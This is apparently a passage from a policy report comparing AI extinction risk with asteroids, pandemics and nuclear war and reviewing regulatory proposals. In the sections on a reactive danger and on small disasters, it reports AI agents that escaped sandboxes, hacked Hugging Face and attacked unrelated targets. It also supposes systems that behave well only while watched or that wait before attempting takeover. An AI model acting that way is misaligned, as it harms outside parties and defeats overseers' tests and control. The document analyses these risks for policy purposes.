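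## How AI differs from asteroids and pandemics

Even a precise probability would not show that institutions built for asteroids and pandemics would work for AI. The case for equal treatment also depends on its fourth premise, that the dangers are similar enough for the same tools to work. AI differs from an asteroid in at least six ways, not all of which weaken that case.

### Prevention has a price

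Deflecting an asteroid costs only the price of the spacecraft, because the asteroid has no benefits for people to give up. AI differs because people build it on purpose, for its benefits. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who has taught at Stanford and led AI research at Google and the Chinese company Baidu, made this point to US senators in 2023. In *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*, he compared AI with electricity, which has so many uses that it is hard to sum up what it is good for.

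Slowing AI down would delay those benefits. Suppose a year's delay costs the United States 1 percent of GDP, or about $310 billion. The delay breaks even at a total extinction risk of about 0.09 percent if it removes a tenth of that risk, or about 0.9 percent if it removes only a hundredth. The lost benefits might also include protection against other disasters, such as faster vaccine development.

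This weakens the case for restrictions but hardly affects the case for monitoring. Pandemic policy has the same problem. Lockdowns had serious downsides, and so would a ban on gain-of-function research, if the research is as useful as its defenders say.

### The missing baseline

Asteroid risk has a clear baseline, the rate of impacts if nobody intervenes. Climate change has one too, even though people cause it. A factory owner usually has no commercial reason to care about the factory's carbon dioxide, so emissions without any climate policy make a fairly clear baseline.

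AI has no clear baseline forecast without safety work, because making a system controllable is also part of developing the product. Developers train chatbots to follow instructions, which is a safety measure, partly because customers wouldn't pay for one that ignored them. A forecast that assumes great progress in capability but none in control leaves out companies' existing efforts to avoid that outcome, while one that includes those efforts already counts some of the benefit of safety work.

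One way to judge a proposed rule is to ask what it would add to what companies would do anyway. The answer depends on how far a company's interests match everyone else's. They match well when a coding tool deletes customers' files, but badly when there is a small chance of killing everyone, because shareholders can't lose more than the company is worth. The owners of a $1 trillion company would bear at most about 1/3,400 of the $3.4 quadrillion loss in the break-even calculation. Customers also can't complain about a fault they never see, such as a system that behaves well only while people are able to correct it.

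The lack of a baseline is therefore a good objection to multiplying someone's 10 percent estimate by the value of a whole country, but a much weaker objection to rules about dangers that companies have little financial reason to prevent.

### Competition

Governments share data about asteroids freely because none of them would gain from an impact. But AI developers gain from being first, and governments fear falling behind. The conservative commentator Gary Bauer makes the usual argument in The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026), writing that China is six to nine months behind and would benefit if the United States slowed down. He asks readers to imagine Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and other scientists refusing to work on the atomic bomb while the Nazis were trying to build one.

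The history supports Bauer less than it seems to. Einstein never worked on the bomb, and the German army had largely given up on building one by 1942. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project in late 1944, after learning that Germany no longer had a serious programme. Nearly everyone else kept working, which shows that a country can keep racing after its rival has dropped out.

Rendall and colleagues think that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence, and that the United States should avoid provoking it into doing so. They point out that America might lose such a race. A race could also lead to war, because AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so both sides might overestimate their strength. And the winner might lose control of its superintelligence, which was never a worry with the atomic bomb.

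Competition makes restraint by one company or country less effective. It also strengthens the case for government action, since no company can solve the problem alone. The asteroid warning network is a poor model for that action because its members have no reason to cheat. Nuclear safeguards are a better model, although inspectors can't measure software as simply as they can weigh plutonium.

### A danger that might react

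An asteroid follows the same orbit whether or not anyone is watching. A virus can evolve to escape a vaccine, but it doesn't plan. A capable AI system might recognise a safety test and behave well until the test ends. If so, a rule like the 1 percent threshold for asteroids would be unreliable, because the system could influence the measurement.

Experts disagree about whether anything like this has begun. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, is unworried. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said the agents were doing "exactly what they've been asked to do". He blamed leaky sandboxes, the closed environments that should have contained the agents, and called such incidents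 "totally preventable".

LeCun may well be right about the cause, but a pathogen has no bad intentions either, and it can still escape from a laboratory and do harm. In 2004 the SARS virus escaped from a laboratory in Beijing, infecting nine people and killing one of them. The escape was enough to show that the laboratory needed better containment. LeCun's explanation is therefore a good argument for rules on how companies contain AI agents during tests.

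If later systems work against their containment, those rules will matter more and be harder to introduce. This strengthens the case for acting early and for using laboratory safety, rather than asteroid warnings, as the model.

### Learning from small disasters

Small asteroid impacts are common, and most outbreaks never become pandemics, so people can learn from events that do limited damage. Computer security began in much the same way. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* describes the first internet worm, a program that copied itself from machine to machine in 1988. Its author meant no harm, but the shock led the US Defense Department's research agency to set up the first computer emergency response team. The article recommends preparing for AI's equivalent before it happens.

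Many people who fear extinction from AI think there may be no equivalent warning. A system that wanted to take over but wasn't yet able to would have a reason to wait, so its first serious attempt might be one that people couldn't recover from. The incidents of summer 2026 suggest that weaker systems do give some warning. The companies disclosed them, and other developers could learn from them. But failures by systems that people can easily stop may be poor evidence of how systems that people can't stop would behave.

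Warnings also help only if someone acts on them. Harford (2020), in *Why we fail to prepare for disasters*, notes that preparation surged after the SARS epidemic of 2003 but interest waned after 2004, even though the Covid-19 virus turned out to be a close relation. *Warning shots probably wouldn't change the picture much* argues from the response to Covid-19 that even a real AI disaster might change policy very little. That may be too gloomy, given how much South Korea changed after its 2015 MERS outbreak. Still, waiting for a small disaster to prompt action is risky, even if one is coming.

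### People can refrain

People could decide not to build a dangerous AI, an option they don't have with asteroids. In that respect AI ought to be the easier problem. The law also usually expects more of people who create a danger than of people who are merely exposed to it. The owner of a fireworks factory, for example, has to prevent explosions. Governments can likewise make AI developers pay for precautions, whereas taxpayers have to pay for asteroid surveys.

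AI developers can also agree to slow down, an option that planetary defence lacks. *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (Franzen, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei called on AI companies and countries to cooperate to "pace" the frontier, with more outside observers. Pacing means slowing frontier development by agreement. If such an agreement could hold, it would greatly strengthen the case for treating AI risk like asteroids and pandemics, but a company that offers to slow down when its rivals do has not given anything up yet.

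### Airliners in 1925 and overpopulation on Mars

Someone could accept all six differences and still think it is too early to regulate AI. LeCun has argued this for years by comparing AI to aviation. In Fortune's *Meta's chief A.I. scientist calls A.I. doomers preposterous* (2023), he compared discussing AI safety today to asking people in 1930 about the safety of the turbojet. That October he told the *Financial Times*, in an interview that Today in the Markets reposted, that regulating leading AI models would be like regulating jet airlines in 1925.

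LeCun's May 2024 post, reproduced in Decision Management Community's *Yann LeCun*, gives the fullest version of this argument. He imagines someone in 1925 calling for urgent work on how to control aircraft that carry hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. He writes that jets became safe through "decades of careful engineering and iterative refinements", and that AI will become safe the same way. He wanted to see at least a first idea of how to build AI smarter than a house cat before anyone worried about controlling AI much smarter than people.

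LeCun's post implies that nobody had flown the Atlantic non-stop by 1925, but John Alcock and Arthur Brown did it in 1919. More importantly, governments were already regulating aviation. In 1926 Congress passed the Air Commerce Act, with support from much of the industry, and federal officials began licensing pilots and certifying aircraft. The act contained no rules for jet engines, but officials later extended its certification system to jets. So 1925 was a good time to create an aviation regulator, even though it was far too early to write standards for jets.

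The refinement that LeCun praises also involved fatal accidents. Two Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in the air within three months of each other in 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators traced the cause to metal fatigue and engineers designed later aircraft differently, but this process works only when a failure leaves people alive to learn from it.

In a 2015 interview that appears in Splinter's *The case against killer robots*, Andrew Ng said he didn't work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he didn't work on overpopulation on Mars. He said it might become a serious problem in hundreds of years, but nobody could do anything productive about it yet. In a later written answer, *Andrew Ng, Explains if Artificial Intelligence Is A Threat To Humanity*, he added, "We haven't even landed on the planet yet!"

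A commenter in the 2015 online discussion *Andrew Ng dismisses UFAI concerns* ("UFAI" is short for unfriendly AI) objected that Ng's example, overpopulation on Mars, would be an absurd problem to work on because several other things have to happen first. Overpopulation is also unusually slow and easy to see coming. If a Martian colony of 100 people grew by 2 percent a year, about as fast as the world's population has ever grown, it would take about 465 years to reach a million.

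Several of Ng's reasons for his view are out of date. In 2015 he said that programs for translating English into Chinese were far worse than human translators. In the written answer, he said that nearly all the value of deep learning, the technique behind modern AI, came from data that people had labelled. He hoped for a breakthrough in learning from unlabelled data, but said that no one could predict when it would come. That breakthrough has since happened, and language models now learn mostly from unlabelled text and translate fluently. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. By late 2026, coding agents had a crucial role in building AI itself, as Rendall and colleagues note, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems.

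To use Ng's comparison, people have now landed on Mars. That doesn't make extinction likely, and Ng still calls the warnings science fiction (Constantin, 2026, *Andrew Ng calls the AI extinction warnings science fiction*). But it is hard to defend delaying the work on the grounds that powerful AI is hundreds of years away.

LeCun's house cat comparison is harder to judge because it concerns an animal's ability to learn about the physical world. Brown University (2026) reports that he still sees language models as essentially a dead end. He thinks AI needs a "world model" that can predict the results of an action, which would make it useful for planning. He may be right that a cat understands a kitchen better than any language model does, but an agent doesn't need that understanding to break into a computer network. LeCun's new company, AMI Labs, has raised more than $1 billion to try to build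 the kind of AI he thinks is missing. If regulation is premature only because that AI doesn't exist yet, this effort is a reason to start preparing.

Nobody knows how superintelligence would work, so the comparisons to asteroids and pandemics are good arguments against writing detailed technical standards for it now, but they are weak arguments against reporting rules, inspectors or secure testing, which can be used on AI systems that already exist.

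### The Covid comparison

Lind (2026), in *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, worries more about the reaction to AI than about the technology. The subtitle is "Rushed regulation is bad regulation." Lind argues that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with any threat from AI. He writes that there is no "one" AI, only a tool with different uses in fields such as medicine, commerce and national security. He presents Trump and Lina Khan, the former head of the Federal Trade Commission, as unlikely allies. But Khan's post, as Lind quotes it, also says that "we can and must pursue any new efforts" alongside enforcing existing laws, so she agrees with him only partly, at best. Regulating each use separately would also miss an agent that escapes during testing, before anyone has sold it.

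*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) makes a broader case for doing less. It describes a pattern in which new technology provokes wonder, then fear, then laws that protect established companies and discourage experiments. It argues for relying instead on the common law, the general rules that judges develop case by case. Those rules have adapted well to many inventions, but judges adapt them by deciding lawsuits, which would be impossible after human extinction.

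Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* makes a more detailed argument from Covid-19. It argues that governments get less feedback about their mistakes when they act to prevent a catastrophe, and that they can describe failures as necessary and keep information secret for security reasons. This is a serious objection to emergency powers over AI.

CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom* uses the pandemic to question the experts themselves. It calls AI the latest in a series of panics that have all proved wrong. One example it gives is a 2019 prediction that a pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions of people, which it contrasts with Covid-19's 7 million deaths in three years. But 7 million is roughly the number of deaths countries reported. WHO estimated about 15 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the prediction was much closer than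 it looks. Past extinction warnings that failed are also weak evidence against a new one, because nobody would have survived to record a correct one.

Covid-19 also showed the danger of being unprepared. The Lancet Commission, a group of experts who reviewed the pandemic, called the response a "massive global failure", according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center. Many governments had too few tests and masks in early 2020, so they had little choice but to close schools and businesses. South Korea had tests ready and never imposed a national lockdown.

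Preparation can therefore be good protection against the kind of overreaction Lind fears. Anyone who thinks the Covid-19 lockdowns were a disaster has a reason to oppose hurried restrictions, and also to want governments to decide now, while things are calm, what they would do after a serious AI incident and when any emergency powers would expire.

### The closest match

AI has much more in common with engineered pandemics and nuclear war than with asteroids. Engineered pathogens are probably the closest match. Like AI, they can be developed in private laboratories, through research that often has peaceful uses, and with materials that are easier to obtain than plutonium. Pathogens and software can also both copy themselves.

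Governments have handled dangerous biological research rather badly, which is a problem for supporters of equal treatment. Privately funded laboratories can largely avoid the US rules on such research, so copying those rules for AI would leave large gaps.

| | Asteroid | Natural pandemic | Engineered pandemic | Nuclear war | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do people create the danger? | No | Partly, for example through wildlife trade | Yes | Yes | Yes |
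| Does prevention mean giving up benefits? | No | Yes, if it restricts trade or travel | Yes, some medical research | Yes, in the view of states that rely on deterrence | Yes, potentially very large ones |
| Is there a clear baseline without mitigation? | Yes | Roughly | No | No | No |
| Does competition increase the danger? | No | Rarely, though countries may hide outbreaks | Yes, in weapons programmes | Yes | Yes |
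| Can the danger react to countermeasures? | No | Only by evolving | Yes, if attackers plan around them | Yes, through the other side's decisions | Possibly, by planning |
| Are there smaller events to learn from? | Yes, many | Yes, many | Some laboratory leaks | Two bombings in 1945 and several false alarms | Some, including the 2026 incidents |
| Could people choose not to create it? | No | Only in part | Yes | Yes | Yes, if competitors also hold back |

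## What those who want equal treatment propose

People who want governments to handle AI like asteroids, pandemics and nuclear weapons have proposed measures ranging from regular reports to a worldwide ban on superintelligence. Most of the measures copy an existing institution, and two borrow from aviation and banking.

| Measure | Model it copies | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment and testing | Climate science panels and asteroid surveys | Under way, mostly voluntary |
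| Disclosure and incident reporting | Outbreak notification | Law in California and the EU; New York's law takes effect in January 2027 |
| Approval before release | Aircraft certification | Proposal only |
| Pacing | Bank supervision | Proposal, with some voluntary steps by Anthropic |
| Prohibition by treaty | Nuclear non-proliferation | Proposal only |

### Assessment and testing

The mildest measure is to study the danger, which US law has required since December 2022. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, introduced by senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, requires the Department of Homeland Security to assess disasters that could set back civilisation within 30 years. The act lists pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, severe climate change and threats from emerging technologies. The department must also plan how to protect the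 public in such a disaster and test the plan in an exercise.

RAND, a research organisation that often works for the US government, carried out the assessment and published it in October 2024. Its researchers covered AI alongside asteroids and pandemics, and considered whether AI might disempower people as well as the damage it might do to economies and infrastructure. But the act calls for a new assessment only every ten years. That interval is short enough for supervolcanoes but much too long for AI, since RAND published its assessment nearly two years before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

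Two international bodies review the science of AI without telling governments what to do, much like the UN's climate panel. Bengio's team has published the *International AI Safety Report* about once a year since January 2025. The team describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose useless measures, while those that wait for strong evidence may act too late. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel that covers only non-military AI. The United States voted against the list of members.

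Some governments also test models themselves. Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine frontier models, sometimes before release, but they depend on companies for access. Goryachev describes a voluntary White House framework, finalised by early August 2026, under which Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed to testing up to 30 days before a public release.

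The White House added another voluntary agreement on 29 September, two weeks after Trump called the danger a hoax. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a one-page accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "self-policing". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

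Amodei has a point, because a company can ignore a bad result from a voluntary test. Supporters of testing can reply that it costs little, restricts nobody and gives governments staff who know how to examine a model. Any stricter law would need such staff. But unlike an asteroid being surveyed, a capable model might recognise that it is being tested and behave differently.

### Disclosure and incident reporting

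California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP to disclose safety information to the public and the state. A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one arithmetic step, such as an addition, and the total roughly measures the computing power used to train a model. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and explain how they have applied it to each new frontier model.

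The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

- expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
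- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. They may not punish employees who warn the authorities about catastrophic risks.

New York's RAISE Act is similar to California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. The version that legislators passed in 2025 covered "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

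The European Union's AI Act uses a broader idea, systemic risk. This is a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models, could significantly affect the EU market, public health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and could spread widely. The act presumes that a model is capable enough to pose such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of California's threshold. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply, though Meta refused. Signatories must examine four risks in every case: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

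All these definitions cover harms far smaller than extinction. California's would include an incident that killed 60 people, which would not be a global catastrophe by any reasonable standard. These low thresholds make the laws easier to defend, because a legislator can support them without believing that AI might kill everyone. They also suit AI risk because smaller failures may be the only warning of a larger one.

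In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei gives another reason for starting with disclosure. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so detailed rules might have missed the most important ones. He says Anthropic's own voluntary safety policy had this problem. A fixed list of requirements could take up nearly all of the staff's compliance time with things that hardly mattered and still omit some of the biggest risks. Anthropic therefore supported the laws in California, New York and Illinois, expecting the information they produced to help governments write better rules later.

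OpenAI wants something similar at the federal level. Its June 2026 proposal included what it called "reverse federalism", in which Congress would turn recent and pending state laws into national ones, according to Fatima Faisal Khan's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

The main weakness of disclosure is that governments learn mostly what companies choose to notice. On the day of the White House accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Whistleblower protections and penalties partly address this, but California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the companies that must publish plans. The EU can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue.

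Companies may also fear being punished for reporting, as South Africa was when other countries restricted travel from it after it reported the Omicron variant. A developer that promptly reports an escaped AI agent could lose customers to a rival that says nothing. California reduces this risk by exempting incident reports from its public records law.

### The Paris Call and the UN

In November 2026 some governments tried to extend testing and reporting across borders. A meeting hosted by President Emmanuel Macron of France on the 9th produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments as signatories, including those of Britain, Canada, France and Japan, along with nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, counted six countries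 and ten companies. By either count, the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions.

The signatories promised to develop a common way to evaluate frontier models and to publish the results that aren't sensitive. They also agreed to share information about serious incidents, including failures to control AI. Developers committed to having a way to shut down their models, even during training and internal use. They were more cautious about outside evaluators, promising to support their work "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

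The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration was too weak, and it does not set a level of risk at which anyone must stop. It is still more specific than the 2023 statement on extinction. Shared definitions and test methods would also help governments agree on a limit later. However, the Paris Call does not include the United States and China, the governments whose agreement matters most. Those two have made a small start of their own. Amodei notes that the White House took steps in September to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

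Two weeks after the Paris meeting, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked all countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The deadline looks optimistic. Governments adopted the Pandemic Agreement in May 2025 and are still arguing about its annex, even though they were negotiating soon after a pandemic killed millions of people.

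### Approval before release

By June 2026 Amodei had concluded that disclosure was no longer enough. He pointed to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model whose ability to find security flaws had, he wrote, "scrambled the global cybersecurity landscape". He expected serious biological risks to follow and perhaps, soon afterwards, dangers from AI systems acting on their own.

Amodei modelled his plan on the US Federal Aviation Administration, which must certify an aircraft design before airlines can use it. An independent tester would examine every AI model above a certain amount of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three arrive sooner. If the tester found an unacceptable risk, the government could block the release or reverse it. The testers could work for a government agency or for private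 organisations that the government licenses and inspects. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report incidents in the four areas.

Others in the industry support the plan, but it is not law. Hassabis has called for a body to review models before launch, and Congressman Lieu, who signed the 2023 statement, has proposed a "kill-switch" bill. The Trump administration has so far preferred voluntary testing.

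Aviation is an imperfect model for regulating AI because an AI system, unlike an aircraft in its hangar, can harm outsiders before it is released. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so an inspection just before release would have come too late. Amodei had changed his plan by November. According to Parekh's (2026) summary in *AI*, the new version would require a risk assessment whenever a frontier model starts training or internal use, and would let the government block training as well as releases.

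A government could use that much power to punish companies it dislikes. Amodei, whom Basu describes as a "MAGA bogeyman", has personal reasons to worry about this. He would limit the government to the four named dangers and wants safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but his June essay does not specify those safeguards. He also thinks that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of very powerful AI. If he is right, the details of the safeguards matter about as much as the testing.

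Others who want equal treatment think approval would be too weak. An aviation inspector can use decades of knowledge about how aircraft fail, but nobody has similar knowledge about superintelligence, so a regulator might approve a dangerous system in good faith. Amodei partly accepts this. He writes that the most powerful AI may soon look less like aircraft and more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", and that governments might then need harsher measures. In June, he did not want to introduce them.

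### Preparing to slow down

The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* reports that Anthropic asked in June 2026 for a way to pace frontier AI development. The company was worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. As of May, Anthropic's model Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code added to the company's codebase.

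Anthropic said that a pause by one company would mostly give the lead to a competitor. An effective pause would need several leading developers to agree on what would trigger it, what would end it and who would oversee it. They would also need a way to check that their rivals had stopped. None of this existed, and Anthropic offered to convene talks about it.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the problem as a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Each company might prefer that everyone slow down rather than that everyone race. But a company can gain by speeding up if its rivals slow down, and it loses by slowing down alone if they keep racing. So all of them may keep racing even if none wants to. Verification matters because it lets each company see whether the others have actually slowed down.

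On 28 July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. By 4 August it had more than 1,300 signatures, and *STATEMENT* (2026), from Congressman Josh Gottheimer's office, announced his support.

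The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, or propose a speed limit, a trigger or an agency. Mowshowitz, a blogger who wants much stronger action, strongly endorses the request in the commentary *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and describes it as preparation for future coordination. The request is far milder than the 2023 open letter that Marcus signed, which demanded an immediate six-month pause.

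The Next Web reports that critics attacked even this modest request. The economist Christian Catalini doubted that China would hold back while American companies slowed down. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, thought the companies were acting in bad faith, because they could simply stop. Others suspected that large companies wanted to keep out competitors. Meta was visibly divided. On the day its chief scientist signed, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that rival companies' talk was full of doom.

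The statement already contained a reply to Sinofsky, which was that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. This pressure explains why the signatories want government help, but not what they would do without it. Bessent gave little reason to expect that help when he said in September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

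Some state politicians were already asking for more than preparation. In a letter that the New York State Assembly (2026) published on 4 September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws told the companies to set up a pacing framework immediately. They wanted it to last until progress on safety had clearly overtaken progress on capability.

### Amodei's pacing plan

A week later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for an actual slowdown for two reasons. First, AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. Second, the agents that attacked Hugging Face had pursued their goal together, attacking targets unrelated to their task. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

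Amodei thought the 2023 proposals for a pause made little sense because researchers could not have used the time well. Studying the models of that period to learn how to control powerful agents would have been like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can learn from their failures. He believes that an extra year or two before AI becomes critically dangerous could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers spend it on safety.

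The plan has three parts:

- Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access its employees have. The evaluators check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
- Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Governments would need to help, partly because competition law can forbid rivals to agree on how fast to develop their products.
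- Democratic governments seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian states, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei proposes resident evaluators to address the verification problem. He takes the idea from banking, where some government supervisors work inside the banks they oversee, and Anthropic has started working with such evaluators. They could be quite effective within one country, since an evaluator who works alongside the engineers is harder to fool than one who receives a finished model. But they would not help reveal a secret project in another country.

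Competition from China also limits how long the democracies could slow down by themselves. Amodei estimates that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a delay of one or two years would use up the whole lead. He replies that the United States can preserve its lead for longer by restricting the chips and equipment China needs, and that it has time for reasonable precautions. The argument therefore depends on whether export controls slow China by at least as much as pacing slows the United States.

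In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in late November, Amodei (2026) recommends a legal limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it. Another rule would bar companies from training or releasing models whose safety had not kept up with their capabilities.

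Anthropic also acted without waiting for a law. It adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment and delayed the main stage of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Parekh adds that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, and has paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

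Olle Häggström, who also fears extinction, found the 14 days almost absurd. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, supposes that six more generations of models will bring AI to the point where Anthropic can no longer stop it. Six waits of 14 days would then delay that point by 84 days. Even that estimate is generous, because he assumes no progress during the waits, whereas Anthropic's researchers could keep working with older models.

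On Häggström's assumptions, the proposed law's waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 360 to 540 days, roughly the lower half of the one to two years Amodei wants. Anthropic's voluntary wait of 14 days per generation would take 26 generations to add up to a year. It is therefore better understood as a trial of the rule than as a serious delay, and Amodei himself calls it a "first small step".

Häggström and Alexander also disagree about what an AI company should do if no others agree to stop. Häggström thinks that anyone on course to destroy the world should stop unconditionally. He supports a position called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness", as do Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum. Alexander thinks extinction is fairly likely, but he argues against SURA and would prefer that a cautious company keep developing AI.

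Amodei justifies staying in the field with what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company that adopts good safety practices attracts staff and customers, and competitors copy it. He acknowledges that leading the field also speeds it up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that even the best of these practices are "woefully inadequate", so it isn't worth drawing competitors into both the race on safety and the race to build AI. But he agrees with Amodei that states should stay free to pass stricter laws than Congress, and that obeying safety rules shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits.

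In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Dave Karpf (2026) accepts that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but objects to letting the industry decide how to slow it. He points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when Amodei made his proposal. Pacing by agreement could leave a few companies in charge of a very powerful technology and facing less competition. Amodei's preference for legislation and outside evaluators partly addresses these concerns, but as long as the pacing is voluntary, Anthropic decides when its own delay ends.

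### Prohibition by treaty

Some people want more than a slowdown. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a call to prohibit superintelligence until the public strongly supports it and scientists broadly agree that it can be safe. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed the call by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted a treaty to carry out such a ban. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, argue that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable and that AI developers are not on track to control superintelligence. Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition and sit on its governing council,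 and other countries would join. People could keep using existing AI, but nobody could train much more powerful systems, potentially for decades.

The treaty would control training by counting FLOP, as the laws in California and Europe do, but its limits are far lower.

| FLOP used in training | Rule above this level |
|---|---|
| 10^22 | Under the treaty, developers need approval and monitoring |
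| 10^24 | Under the treaty, training is illegal |
| 10^25 | The EU presumes that the model may pose a systemic risk |
| 10^26 | California counts the model as a frontier model |

The treaty would ban models trained with more than a hundredth of the computing power at which California's law starts to apply. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about four times the treaty's limit. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better methods let developers get more capability from the same computation each year.

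Governments would enforce the limits by tracking the specialised chips that AI training needs. Very few companies can make these chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory. Intelligence agencies and police would look for existing chips through sales records, electricity use and whistleblowers. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep their chips in a monitored facility.

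If each chip performs about 10^15 useful operations a second, a group that stayed within that limit of 16 chips would pass 10^22 FLOP in about a week but take about two years to reach 10^24. A small group could therefore evade the approval rule quite easily, but to break the ban it would have to wait much longer or use many more chips.

The comparison with nuclear safeguards works fairly well for chips, which are physical, expensive and hard to make, but much less well for ideas. Better algorithms could make a small amount of computing power dangerous, so the treaty would also ban some AI research. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to find violations, because ideas don't leave particles to swab for, as nuclear material does. Scher and colleagues admit that advances in AI could make the agreement less effective. This problem has probably grown since they wrote, because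 AI systems now do more of the research.

The treaty would also give its enforcers enormous power. Besides imposing sanctions, its members could "disrupt" a project that refused to stop. Scher and colleagues concede that this creates some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the current race creates more. They also accept other drawbacks, including the loss of useful AI and of the American lead, and acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to sign.

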